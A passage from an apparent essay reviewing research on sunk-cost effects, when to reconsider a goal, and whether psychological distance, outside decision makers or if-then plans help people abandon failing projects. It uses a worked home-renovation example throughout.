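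Liberman proposes pairing the first intention with a desire to keep it, but *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that the desire would fail in the same way, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. These objections are about whether a resolution can hold, so they leave open whether it would be reasonable to keep one that did. The defence suits cravings better than new information, because the smoker's change of mind will probably reverse by morning, while the rot will still be in the joists.

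### Can it be reasonable to honour a sunk cost?

Defending stable intentions is not the same as defending the sunk-cost effect. A person can buy an opera ticket just to have the option of going, without firmly intending to go, and still feel on the night that they ought to use it. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), uses this case to argue that something other than a stable intention explains the feeling.

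Suppose someone paid $100 for the ticket but would stay at home if they had found it in the street. Doody compares this with someone who asks the box office to change a $1,000 bill and is mistakenly given a ticket in place of one of the $100 bills. This person has also lost $100 but feels little pressure to go. Similarly, someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and then has perfect weather feels no urge to wear it.

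Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a believable story in which their decisions have gone well. Going to the opera hides that the buyer no longer wants to see it, but wearing a raincoat in the sun hides nothing because everyone can see that it isn't raining.

Doody argues that this wish is reasonable. People need others to cooperate with them, and they prefer partners who are predictable and successful. Observers also tend to judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they know luck was involved. People who covered up their losing bets would therefore have done better socially, and over time humans came to want a flattering story for its own sake. Doody compares this to a taste for sweetness. People have that taste because sugar contains energy, but having it makes it reasonable to enjoy a sweetener that contains none.

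The account also covers cases in which past spending makes people quit. For example, someone may buy an old house to renovate and sell, only for the market to fall so far that the project will lose money overall. Some people then want to sell the house as it stands, even though they would finish the work if the house had been a gift. A habit of keeping to plans cannot explain this. Doody suggests that selling early and putting the money elsewhere makes the loss less obvious.

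The strongest reply is that none of this is really honouring a sunk cost. Doody illustrates the objection with opera tickets that explode if nobody uses them. Going would be rational, but only to stay alive. A good reputation is likewise a future benefit. If *R* is what the owner gains by not looking foolish, the rule about past spending becomes "go on if *pV* + *R* is greater than *C*", which still leaves out the 60,000 euros. With the earlier figures, finishing the house after the rot loses 10,000 euros on average, so finishing is worthwhile only if *R* is greater than that.

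The desire may not deserve so much weight. Explaining where a desire came from does not show that acting on it is wise. The taste for sweetness can be explained too, yet it leads people to eat too much sugar. If the neighbours already know about the rot, finishing the house may hide no more than the raincoat does.

Doody also discusses Robert Nozick's defence of honouring sunk costs. People who know they have this tendency can use it on themselves, for instance by buying an expensive gym membership so that they will feel obliged to exercise. Critics reply that this shows the tendency is useful, but not that money already spent is a good reason to go to the gym.

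### When to look again

If some resistance to reconsidering is reasonable, the next problem is how much. A simple rule compares what a person can expect to gain by looking again with what looking costs. Let *p* be the chance that a better option exists, *g* the gain from switching to it, and *k* the cost of looking:

look again if *p* × *g* > *k*

Suppose stopping to reconsider a goal has a cost of 5 and a 0.1 chance of revealing something worth 30. The expected gain is 3, which is less than the cost, so the person should carry on, even though they may be missing something worth 30. If the chance were 0.5, the expected gain would be 15, so they should stop and think. The break-even chance is 5/30, or about 17%.

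Suppose a proper reappraisal, with a surveyor and a new quote, would cost the homeowner 1,500 euros, and stopping would save 10,000 euros if the project is no longer worth finishing. The reappraisal is worth paying for if there is more than a 15% chance that the project has reached that point. That chance might be 2% in an ordinary week of plastering, but it is far higher after the builder finds rot.

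However, working out *p* and *g* can take as much thought as the decision itself. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), Cariani requires that, for any rule of this kind, checking whether to reconsider must take much less thought than reconsidering. Otherwise, the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. People therefore need an easy-to-check sign that something has changed, even if it is sometimes wrong.

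The example shows how much a rough sign can help. Suppose that each week there is a 10% chance of a better option, with the same gain of 30 and cost of 5. A free warning sign appears in 80% of the weeks with a better option and in 10% of the others. It therefore appears in 8% + 9% = 17% of all weeks, and when it does, the chance of a better option is 8/17, or 47%.

| Policy | Average result per week |
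|---|---|
| Never look | 0 |
| Look every week | 0.1 × 30 − 5 = −2 |
| Look only when the sign appears | 0.08 × 30 − 0.17 × 5 = 1.55 |
| Look only when there is a better option | 0.1 × (30 − 5) = 2.5 |

No real agent can follow the last policy. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent knew when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the deliberation and make the change. Under any realistic policy, an agent will therefore sometimes deliberate when it won't lead to a worthwhile change, and sometimes fail to deliberate when it would.

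They illustrate this with a robot that goes to fix a computer display and brings a replacement tube. If somebody has simply turned the contrast down, dropping the plan is clearly worthwhile. If the old tube is repairable and repairing it would be slightly better, working this out may take more time than the repair would save. Ignoring a slightly better spare tube is sensible if comparing the tubes would delay important jobs, but a mistake if the comparison is easy. A robot that reconsiders more readily misses fewer worthwhile changes of plan but wastes more time deliberating.

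How readily an agent should reconsider its goal depends on how fast things change. Cariani describes simulations in which an agent moves around a grid, filling holes for points while new holes appear. Agents that always finish what they have started do best when the grid changes slowly, while agents that constantly reconsider do best when it changes very fast. In another version, the agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current one by a set margin.

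Cariani generalises this last idea. An agent should reconsider when a competing option does well enough on a feature that takes almost no effort to assess. For the homeowner, that could be a price in the estate agent's window. Such a feature can mislead, since a house may be cheap because it has rot of its own. But it only has to justify a closer look, and the owner can still decide to keep renovating.

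### Do people persist as the rule would have them?

Some behaviour looks like a rough version of the rule. Players in the fishing task kept responding to changes in their own catch while neglecting the others, so they were checking one quantity, which takes little effort. Holton and colleagues note that animals seem to do something similar when they leave a feeding place, since a model that compares the place's yield with a remembered average predicts their choices well. Judging a goal by its momentum also takes little effort, and it did well in the card game as long as the odds changed slowly.

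Other results are harder to explain this way. The fishing offers were on the screen at every turn, so looking took almost no effort, and card players knew when the odds had changed. Perhaps the main deterrent was the effort of changing course. In the fishing task, a full net earned 25 pence and took roughly six to eight turns to fill, so a turn was worth three or four pence. A persistence bias of three turns would be reasonable if changing course felt as bad as losing about ten pence. That isn't absurd, but nobody measured the effort separately, so the figure only restates the bias in money.

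A proper test would vary the three parts of the rule within one task. People who follow the rule should look again more often when the odds change often, when the possible gain is large and when looking is easy. If they persisted equally in all conditions, a fixed habit would describe their behaviour better. Such a habit could still be reasonable by Bratman's standard if it works well across the situations people usually meet, so the defence is difficult to test with any single experiment.

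### The price of thinking again

Reconsidering a goal takes time, and it may also worsen performance and mood. In the experiment by Armor and Taylor, the deliberators expected less of themselves than the planners did and also performed worse. The planners' optimism was therefore at least partly useful, and a procedure that removes it may also reduce performance. This fits the finding by Brandstätter and colleagues that planners returned a report sooner. In the experiments by Taylor and Gollwitzer, deliberating also made people feel worse and think less of themselves.

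Some of the gap may reflect a benefit of planning rather than harm from deliberation. Someone who reconsiders a goal halfway through and then returns to it might also recover quickly. But if the loss lasts, it should count against looking again. In the example, if a dip in performance loses another 4, *k* rises from 5 to 9, and looking again is worthwhile only if the chance of a better option is above 30%.

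Better performance helps only if the goal is still worth reaching. For an owner whose house is no longer worth finishing, weighing the pros and cons impartially is more useful than working faster.

### When persistence is still an error

Even on this view, ignoring decisive information that takes little effort to get is a mistake. As the effort of looking approaches zero, looking becomes worthwhile under the rule at almost any chance of a better option. If the gain is 30 and the effort of looking counts as 0.1 on the same scale, the break-even chance is one in 300. An owner who leaves the surveyor's letter unopened saves a minute's reading and risks tens of thousands of euros. None of the defences covers this case, because the letter takes almost no thought, it is not a temptation, and enthusiasm for the work is no use if the house will not be worth what it costs to finish.

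Persistence is also an error if it reduces the reward a person gets in the environment where they are acting, after allowing for the effort of reconsidering. One missed opportunity can't show this, because even a good policy misses some. Showing it requires many decisions in the same setting and a comparison with people or policies that reconsider more readily. The fishing task offers a little evidence of this kind, since the few patients with vmPFC damage persisted less and filled their nets faster than the other patients did.

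People may also carry a habit from a slow-changing environment into a fast one and need time to learn that it no longer suits them. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust its threshold for reconsidering, raising it when it has wasted time deliberating and lowering it when it has missed good options. A player who stays too long with octopus in the first few nets may only be learning how the offers move, but one who still does so after several hundred turns, with every offer in plain view, has had plenty of chances to adjust.

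## Does psychological distance reduce the bias?

Psychologists have studied two versions of the common advice to step back from a troubled project. Both are called "distance", but they can lead to opposite decisions about the same project.

### Two meanings of distance

Self-distancing means viewing one's own situation as an outside observer would. The homeowner with the rotten joists might ask what a neighbour would think of the new quote. The neighbour isn't eager for the finished house, so taking the neighbour's view may help the owner judge the evidence more impartially.

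Construal level theory holds that the more distant something seems, the more abstractly people think about it, focusing more on its purpose and less on its practical details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory's four kinds of distance. Something can be far away in time or space, concern someone unlike oneself, or be unlikely to happen. For example, a family planning a renovation for next year would think mostly about having a better home, but the day before work starts they would think more about the skip in the drive and calling the plumber.

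A goal's purpose mostly concerns whether it is desirable, and its practical details whether it is feasible. The theory therefore predicts that people give more weight to desirability and less to feasibility when a goal is distant. Liberman and Trope (1998) found this pattern when students decided whether to attend a guest lecture in the near or distant future.

To see what this could do to a failing project, suppose the owner rates it out of ten for desirability and feasibility, then combines the ratings:

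score = *w* × desirability + (1 − *w*) × feasibility

Here *w* is the weight on desirability, and the owner continues if the score is at least 6. After the rot, the finished house still rates 9 for desirability but only 3 for feasibility. If *w* is 0.4, the score is 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4 and the owner stops. If *w* is 0.7, the score is 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2 and the owner continues, although the house is the same. On this theory, thinking more abstractly about an attractive but failing project should make people persist with it.

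Abstract thinking should have the opposite effect on a project that is easy to finish but not very desirable. If desirability is 3 and feasibility is 9, the score is 6.6 when *w* is 0.4 and 4.8 when *w* is 0.7, so only the owner who thinks abstractly stops.

Self-distancing should change the ratings rather than the weight. An owner who badly wants the house might rate its feasibility at 6, which gives a score of 7.2 when *w* is 0.4. Looking at the project as the neighbour would, the owner lowers the rating to 3, gets 5.4 and stops. But seeing oneself as another person would also add social distance. If that raised *w* to 0.7, the score would return to 7.2, and the owner would carry on despite seeing the risks more accurately.

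### Reasoning about oneself from the outside

Kross and Grossmann (2012), in *Boosting wisdom*, tested whether people reason more wisely about their own concerns when they view them from a distance. One experiment concerned career prospects for unemployed people during a recession. In the other, run around the 2008 US presidential election, participants thought about how society would change if their candidate lost.

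In both cases, a distanced perspective improved what the researchers call wise reasoning. People showed more intellectual humility and more "dialecticism" (roughly, recognising that situations change and that opposing views can each be partly right). They were also more open to cooperation, and in the election experiment they were more willing to join a bipartisan group.

These outcomes do not measure accuracy. An owner could admit they might be wrong about the joists, accept that house prices may change, and still expect the remaining work to cost 50,000 euros when it will cost 70,000. To test accuracy, the researchers could have asked unemployed participants when they expected to find work and then checked when they did.

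Humility could still help the owner indirectly. An owner who thinks the work could cost anything from 30,000 to 75,000 euros has much more reason to ask for another quote than one who is sure it will cost between 45,000 and 55,000, even though the middle of the wider range is hardly any closer to the true cost.

Choices between gambles allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare each choice with its expected value, the average result if the person made the same choice many times. For example, a 50% chance of 100 euros is worth 50 euros on average, so someone who prefers a sure 40 euros gives up 10 euros on average. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, participants made such choices for themselves and for other people. Their choices came closer to expected value the more distant the other person was from them.

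Carelessness with other people's money is one possible explanation, but it would not account for the roughly 10% of participants who took too many risks for themselves and fewer for others. That group was too small for a reliable test, however, and their choices may have changed because people who give extreme answers once tend to give less extreme ones the next time, whoever they are choosing for.

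*Who's been framed?* similarly found that framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are described differently, were weaker in financial gambles made for others than in those made for oneself. However, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, a meta-analysis, found no overall difference in risk-taking between decisions for oneself and for others, and only weak evidence that social distance matters.

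Expected value is also a debatable standard for a single large decision. An owner who could not afford to lose 70,000 euros may be right to avoid a gamble that a stranger would take on their behalf. Deciding for somebody else is also different from imagining oneself as somebody else, because an owner who pictures the neighbour's view still knows the plan in detail and wants the house.

### Are observers less biased about sunk costs?

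If an outside view helps people ignore past spending, real outsiders should find it easier to ignore. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) compared the two perspectives in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*. In one scenario, a babysitter takes their niece and nephew to a film that turns out to be boring. The tickets either cost $50 or were free. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the babysitter was to keep watching.

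In the second of three experiments, 130 people read scenarios about either themselves or a stranger. Participants judged continuing more likely when more had already been spent, and this effect did not reliably differ between the two groups. With about 65 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants. People changed their own choices because of money that somebody else had spent. For instance, they might sit through a dull concert because a friend had paid for the tickets. A wish to justify their own past decision cannot explain this, since the friend made the decision. They may instead have wanted to avoid offending the friend, a future consequence that even a strictly forward-looking person would consider.

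Predicting what Bradley will do is also different from judging what he should do. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, report that people often expect both themselves and others to fall for sunk costs. Participants who said Bradley would stay in the cinema may therefore have been predicting a mistake without making it themselves.

In two experiments, Chen, Güney and John (2024, *Sunk cost effects for thee but not for me*) found a larger sunk-cost effect when people predicted what someone else would do than when they suggested what that person should do. This held for both strangers and people close to the participant. But the researchers found no evidence that people were more biased when deciding for themselves than when deciding for someone close to them.

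The most promising way for the owner to self-distance is therefore to ask what they would advise somebody else to do. Asking what a neighbour would expect them to do could bring the sunk cost back into the decision, because the neighbour may expect them to finish. Participants were advising other people, so the evidence doesn't show that even the advice question works on one's own project.

Hamzagic and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the sunk-cost effect shrinks when continuing would hurt somebody. In the harmful version of the cinema scenario, for example, one of the children is terrified. The effect was smaller in harmful scenarios in the first of three experiments, but not reliably smaller in the second. The third experiment had 181 participants and used only the eight scenarios that worked best. In that experiment, past spending raised the ratings by 9.8 points in harmless scenarios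 and 4.3 points in harmful ones.

A Bayes factor of about 28 favoured a smaller effect in the harmful scenarios over an equal or larger one, but a conventional test of the same data gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.067). Any difference may have arisen simply because people were already reluctant to continue when a child was frightened, which left less room for past spending to influence their ratings. Harm to others also adds a new reason to stop, so it can lead to a better decision without making anyone better at ignoring what they have spent.

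### Handing the decision to someone new

An organisation can give the decision to an actual outsider instead of asking people to imagine themselves as one. This has been standard advice since Staw's experiment, in which participants gave a failing division less new money if a predecessor had chosen it. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) argue in *Vicarious Entrapment* that the advice fails when the successor feels connected to the person who made the original decision.

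In their first experiment, 55 students read that "BG", a male student, had invested 5 million dollars in one of a company's two divisions, which then did worse than the other. The students took over as vice president and divided another 10 million dollars between the two divisions. Some had first imagined BG's thoughts and feelings as he made his decision, and others had tried to stay objective. Those who had taken BG's perspective gave the division he had chosen 5.29 million on average, and the others gave it 3.87 million.

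The comparison group also received an instruction, so perspective-taking may have raised the figure or objectivity may have lowered it. The second experiment, with 54 students, used a comparison group with no such instruction. Participants wrote about a day in the life of "NS", some of them while seeing the world through his eyes, and then learned that NS had hired an employee who performed badly. Those who had taken NS's perspective gave the employee a larger pay rise and more holiday than the others did. This supports the idea that feeling connected to the person who made the earlier decision causes the bias, although imagining another person's life could also make people more generous to everyone.

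The third experiment did not mention the predecessor's feelings. Its 33 participants were economics students, who presumably knew that past spending should not count. They wrote about working either with other people or alone, then divided money between two divisions as in the first experiment. Those who had written about working with others gave the predecessor's division 5.45 million, compared with 3.33 million from those who had written about working alone.

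These students also rated how they felt about themselves after learning that the predecessor's choice had gone badly. Those who had written about working with others felt worse than the rest, and this statistically explained part of the difference in investment. Gunia and colleagues conclude that these students were justifying the decision on the predecessor's behalf. But on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", their average rating was 3.00, which is neutral, while the others felt slightly good on average.

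The samples are small, and the first two results are only just significant (*p* = 0.04 in both). An even split would give each division 5 million, so the connected successors did not favour the losing division by much. They mainly failed to shift money away from it. Whether that was a mistake depends on what each division would earn from the new money, which past performance predicts only roughly.

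The renovation shows how a connection could mislead a successor. After the rot, finishing the house is worth 60,000 euros on average and costs 70,000. Suppose the owner would also pay 15,000 to avoid looking foolish, which makes finishing seem worth 75,000, so they go on. A stranger who takes over the decision doesn't share the embarrassment and stops. Someone who feels a fraction *f* of it goes on if

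60,000 + *f* × 15,000 > 70,000

which is true whenever *f* is above two-thirds. A spouse might well feel that much of it, and a surveyor who has never met the owner almost certainly would not.

Gunia and colleagues therefore recommend true outsiders, with as little connection to the first decision maker as possible. As an example of the danger, they cite President Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and had increased the number to 537,000 by the time he left office. They accept that the increase had many other causes, so the example illustrates their point but is not evidence for it.

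Outsiders may also lack useful information, such as that the new wiring makes finishing cheaper or that the builder's last estimate was too high. Olivola's results also mean that an outsider may treat someone else's spending as a reason to continue, even without any wish to defend the original decision.

### Abstract thinking and a failing project

Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *Construal level theory and escalation of commitment*, tested whether abstract thinking makes people continue with a failing project, as one would expect from the scores of 5.4 and 7.2. They recruited 154 Dutch economics students, and 151 gave valid answers. The students began with a task that researchers often use to change how abstractly people think. Given a word such as "computer", half wrote an example, such as "laptop", and the other half wrote a category it belongs to, such as "device".

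The students then completed the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each of 25 activities. For locking a door, the choice is between "putting a key in the lock", which describes how, and "securing the house", which describes why. The number of "why" answers measures how abstractly a person is thinking. Finally, the students imagined that they had started developing an app and had run into technical obstacles they might not be able to overcome, and rated how willing they were to continue.

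| Measure | After writing examples | After writing categories |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" answers (out of 25) | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Willingness to continue | 4.37 | 4.48 |
| Points given to feasibility (out of 100, the rest going to desirability) | 56.5 | 57.0 |

All of the differences could easily have arisen by chance. If the points are used as weights, the house that rates 9 for desirability and 3 for feasibility scores 5.61 after the examples and 5.58 after the categories, and the owner would stop in both cases. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on willingness to continue, but the task did not even change the measure of abstract thinking.

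Benschop and colleagues consider whether the students had already been thinking about something distant, which an earlier experiment had found makes people less sensitive to such tasks. But they note that a later attempt to replicate that finding failed. They add that most researchers who used the word task never checked whether it had worked.

They then ignored the two groups and compared students by their questionnaire answers. As the theory predicts, students who gave more "why" answers were more willing to continue, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 (*p* = 0.01). A student who gave five more "why" answers than another would be about 0.4 points more willing to continue, on a scale where the average was 4.4. This counts against the idea that looking at the big picture helps people abandon failing projects.

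Students who thought more abstractly gave fewer points to feasibility, and those who gave it fewer points were more willing to continue. Multiplying these two links (0.17 × 0.49) gives 0.08, or about two-fifths of the total. But the students divided up their points after deciding about the app, so they may have done so to fit their decision. Contrary to the theory, those who thought abstractly did not list fewer drawbacks.

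The analysis also cannot show that abstract thinking caused anyone to continue, since the researchers had failed to change how abstractly people thought. A tendency to see things positively might explain both the abstract thinking scores and the decisions to continue. In tests for the multi-laboratory project, Calderon and colleagues found that people see the "why" descriptions on this questionnaire as more positive than the "how" descriptions. A student who prefers positive descriptions could score high for abstract thinking and also be optimistic about the app.

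Benschop and colleagues found that how abstractly people think accounts for only about 5% of the differences in their willingness to continue. Testing for it would therefore be a poor way to choose a project manager, although the researchers suggest doing so before putting someone in charge of a risky project.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

A failed prime might mean only that the word task doesn't work. Construal level theory makes the broader claim that distance itself makes people think abstractly, and hundreds of experiments have tested its predictions. *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined many of these experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on both abstract thinking and the judgements that are supposed to follow from it.

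If journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect, the average of the published results will overstate it. Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with a method meant to correct for this, and the estimated effect of psychological distance on abstract thinking fell to nearly zero. They also found far more positive results than experiments of that size should produce.

The correction is controversial. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that such methods pull estimates towards zero even when an effect is real, partly because they average in a model that assumes no effect. But the case against the published experiments doesn't depend on this method. An earlier post on the same blog, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), used a different analysis and found no credible evidence in them. It predicted that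 a large replication researchers were then planning would find an effect below *d* = 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues have now published that replication, known as CLIMR, in which 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. Each person took part in one of four experiments, each on a different kind of distance, and completed a version of the questionnaire about keys and doors. The experiments on time and space repeated well-known studies by Liberman and Trope and by Fujita and colleagues. The researchers found no suitable original studies for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same design.

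In the table, a positive effect means that distance made people's answers more abstract, as the theory predicts. The last column gives the difference in how distant the two versions felt to people who rated them separately.

| Distance | Close and distant versions | Original effect (*d*) | Replication effect (*d*) | Difference in felt distance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
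| Space | Moving nearby or to a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Social | A person similar to oneself or very different | – | −0.27 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% or 5% chance of moving house | – | 0.03 | 1.98 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, though barely. On 19 questions, people who imagined acting next year gave 9.41 abstract answers on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined acting tomorrow. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one thinking about next year would give the more abstract answers about 52% of the time. With the original effect of 0.92 standard deviations, the figure would be 74%.

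The social result was clearly the opposite of the prediction, but the questionnaire seems to have produced it. People gave more flattering descriptions of someone like themselves, and the flattering descriptions were usually the abstract ones. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how flattering the descriptions were, the effect disappeared (*d* = 0.006).

The original studies of distance in time and space had 32 and 68 participants. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need nearly 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08. The median experiment in this literature had 70 participants.

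Defenders of the theory dispute these conclusions. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, attributes its results to participants who were inattentive or not answering in their native language, poor translations, and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also reports a new experiment and a reanalysis of some of the replication's data that both show an effect of time.

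Some of these criticisms are easier to answer than others. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not say afterwards when they had been asked to imagine acting. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, though it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Poor translations should have produced different results in different languages, but the researchers found no sign of this. However, the replication used only one questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstract thinking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, and argues against treating the results as a simple pass or fail.

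The questionnaire is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier test by members of the same team, people told directly to think abstractly answered it very differently from people told to think concretely (*d* = 1.42). *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate in a separate project that did not depend on the questionnaire. The replications included 6,513 people in total and used samples two and a half times the original size.

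Both sides could be right that time has some effect, but an effect of about 0.08 would hardly matter for the homeowner. If the correlation in the app study is entirely causal, each standard deviation of abstract thinking makes people 0.21 standard deviations more willing to continue. If imagining the renovation a year from now raises abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations, it would then raise willingness to continue by 0.08 × 0.21, or about 0.02 standard deviations. That is 0.03 points on the app study's scale.

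Distance barely seems to change how abstractly people think, so there is little support for the fear that stepping back could make an owner more stubborn. For the same reason, an owner with an easy but pointless project cannot expect much help from imagining it in the distant future. Telling people directly to think about why they are doing something does change their answers on the questionnaire, but Calderon and colleagues did not test whether it changes how people handle a failing project.

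### Does the goal change, or only the answer?

Most of these experiments asked for a single answer about an imaginary project. The students in the app study had never wanted to build the app, so they had no engaged goal to give up. The same is true of the people who read about Bradley. Kross and Grossmann asked about matters people cared about, but they measured how people reasoned, not whether they gave anything up.

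Psychological distance might change someone's judgement briefly without changing their goal. For example, an owner who imagines on Sunday evening what the neighbour would think might agree that stopping the renovation is sensible, but still want to finish it and go back to choosing tiles on Monday morning.

Handing the decision to a stranger separates it from the goal even more clearly. The stranger, who never had the goal, can stop the renovation while the owner still longs for the house. This is enough if all that matters is avoiding a loss of 10,000 euros, but it may not be if the owner's well-being matters too.

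Gunia and colleagues' results also suggest that a new decision maker can take on some of the old one's commitment. This may happen after a few minutes spent imagining another person's feelings or remembering a time working with others. That is a reason to choose a successor carefully, and to doubt that only the person who first adopted a goal can be committed to it.

Researchers could test self-distancing better by recruiting people halfway through real projects and choosing at random who gets the instruction. They would then compare participants' estimates of the remaining cost with the final bills, and measure commitment again a month later. If distance corrects judgement, the estimates should move closer to the bills even among people who carry on. If it disengages the goal, commitment should still be lower a month later, including among people whose projects are worth finishing.

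## Plans, mindfulness and other ways to reopen a decision

People often start to doubt a failing project without prompting, usually after several setbacks. A technique for reopening a decision is useful only if it helps them reconsider sooner, more accurately or with less distress.

### How goals loosen without help

*Action Crisis and Cost-Benefit Thinking* (Brandstätter and Schüler, 2013) examines the action crisis, in which repeated setbacks leave a person torn between carrying on and giving up. People in this state thought more about the costs and benefits of both options than people whose goals were going well. One late delivery probably wouldn't put the homeowner in this state, but rot in the joists might, after a dispute with the plasterer and a run of unexpected bills.

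Brandstätter, Herrmann and Schüler (2013) report in *The Struggle of Giving Up Personal Goals* that runners who were in an action crisis two weeks before a marathon released more of the stress hormone cortisol and ran a worse race. Their doubts may have slowed them down, but poor training could also have caused both the doubts and the slower running.

Just as planners may overrate their goals, people in a crisis may underrate theirs, because a goal is easier to drop if it seems worthless. In *The Process of Disengagement from Personal Goals* (2017), Ghassemi, Bernecker and colleagues describe how a crisis can make a goal look less desirable and attainable, and how a less attractive goal can make a crisis more likely.

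A crisis also comes late, because it takes repeated setbacks to bring one on, and the person goes on spending in the meantime.

### Weighing the pros and cons again

Asking people to weigh up a goal again can backfire, even though deliberators were usually more cautious than planners. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- Versus Postdecisional Deliberation and Goal Commitment*, found that people who weighed the pros and cons of a goal after deciding to pursue it became more committed to it.

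The explanation they tested is defensiveness. A drawback is useful information to people who are still choosing, but it suggests to people who have already chosen that they chose badly, and they respond by concentrating on the pros. If so, the same exercise should affect people differently before and after a decision. Nenkov and Gollwitzer found this difference, and people who had already decided focused one-sidedly on the pros.

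Suppose the owner lists ten reasons to finish the house and two to stop. That ratio is probably realistic, since the students in Taylor and Gollwitzer's study thought of about five pros for every con once they had chosen a project. The list mostly shows which reasons come to the owner's mind, so it is weaker evidence for finishing than it looks.

This seems to conflict with the research on action crises, in which committed people did reconsider. One difference is that in a crisis the cons come from events, while in the exercise people have to think of them. If this difference matters, committed people should become more committed after the exercise alone, but less committed if they also receive fresh bad news. An experiment could test this by giving the bad news to a random half of the participants.

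### Plans to switch and plans to think

People who decide in advance how to respond to bad news don't have to think of reconsidering on their own when it arrives. An if-then plan, which Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention, links a situation to a response, as in "if the builder finds structural damage, then I will get a new quote". Gollwitzer argues that such plans work because people notice the situation more readily and start the response almost automatically. Most research on these plans is about starting or continuing to pursue a goal, but a plan can also be about stopping.

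Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, tested this with 183 people in Hamburg, who took what they believed was a general-knowledge test. Participants chose whether to see one, two or three questions on each screen. The researchers had them write down why their choice was best, because justifying a choice makes people cling to it.

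Some participants then started the test. The others first told themselves that they would work only with the best strategy, and some of these also planned what to do if the feedback was disappointing. After 20 screens, the computer told everyone that they had done rather poorly on the first ten. On the second ten, it had shown some people that they were improving (nine successes) and others that they were getting worse (one success). Everyone could then keep their strategy or change it.

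| What participants told themselves beforehand | Switched after getting worse | Switched after improving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| To use the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| To use the best strategy, and to switch after disappointing feedback | 58% | 57% |
| To use the best strategy, and to think about how it had been going after disappointing feedback | 70% | 35% |

Intending to use the best strategy made almost no difference. A plan to switch made people switch more whether they were improving or not. A plan to think made them switch more only if they were getting worse. That is more sensible, because someone who is improving has a reason to stay. But each figure comes from only 22 to 24 people, and the test of whether the effect of the plan to think depended on recent performance fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

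The computer made up the feedback regardless of which strategy people used, so the experiment can't show that those who switched made a better decision. They also changed only their method and kept the goal of doing well on the test.

In an earlier pilot study by the same team, planning to switch strategies made people more likely to do so, but it did not make them more dissatisfied with their strategy.

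In a further experiment, 48 students in New York imagined that they had chosen a way of commuting and were often late for work. All of them had a plan either to switch or to think, and half had only 5.5 seconds to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to change. Those who had planned to switch averaged 4.50 without time pressure and 6.67 with it. Those who had planned to think averaged 4.58 without it and 4.08 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Thinking takes time, so a plan to think may be of little use to an owner whose builder wants an answer by noon. Each group had only 12 students, though, and there was no comparison group without a plan.

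### Planning to deliberate

A plan can also prompt deliberation without specifying what to think about. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017), participants planned to deliberate thoroughly if the situation looked unfavourable. In the first experiment, a version of Staw's investment task, 83 people learned that the division they had chosen had done well or badly, then split another 8 million euros between it and the other division.

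Those with the plan put somewhat less of the new money into the division they had chosen (*p* = 0.098), but the effect did not reliably depend on whether the news was good or bad (*p* = 0.57). People who had the plan and received bad news invested less than the other three groups combined (*p* = 0.03). But that comparison can be significant even if the plan has the same effect after good news, and Doerflinger and colleagues consider it safer to conclude that planners invested less whatever the news. If so, the plan made people less loyal to their choice without making them more responsive to evidence.

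The other two experiments used a simplified form of poker, which has the advantage that the chance of losing is known. Players started each round with 310 points and could see their own two cards and the computer's. Five shared cards lay face down, and turning them over cost 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points in turn. A player who paid for all five and won received 620 points, and one who lost received nothing. A player who quit kept the points they had not yet spent.

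Quitting is not always right when losing is likely. Let *q* be the chance of winning. Ignoring draws, paying for the last card is worthwhile if:

620 × *q* > 160

That is true whenever *q* is above 26%, so a player with a 70% chance of losing should still pay. After the first card, with 300 points left, a player who plans to finish the round needs about a 48% chance of winning. So it makes sense to accept worse odds later in the round.

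In the first poker experiment, 63 students planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly and spontaneously if the situation looked unfavourable. The deliberators' choices followed the odds more closely. In the fitted model, they were more likely than the other group to quit when the chance of losing was above about 76%, and less likely when it was lower. In the balloon task, by contrast, deliberators had simply been more timid.

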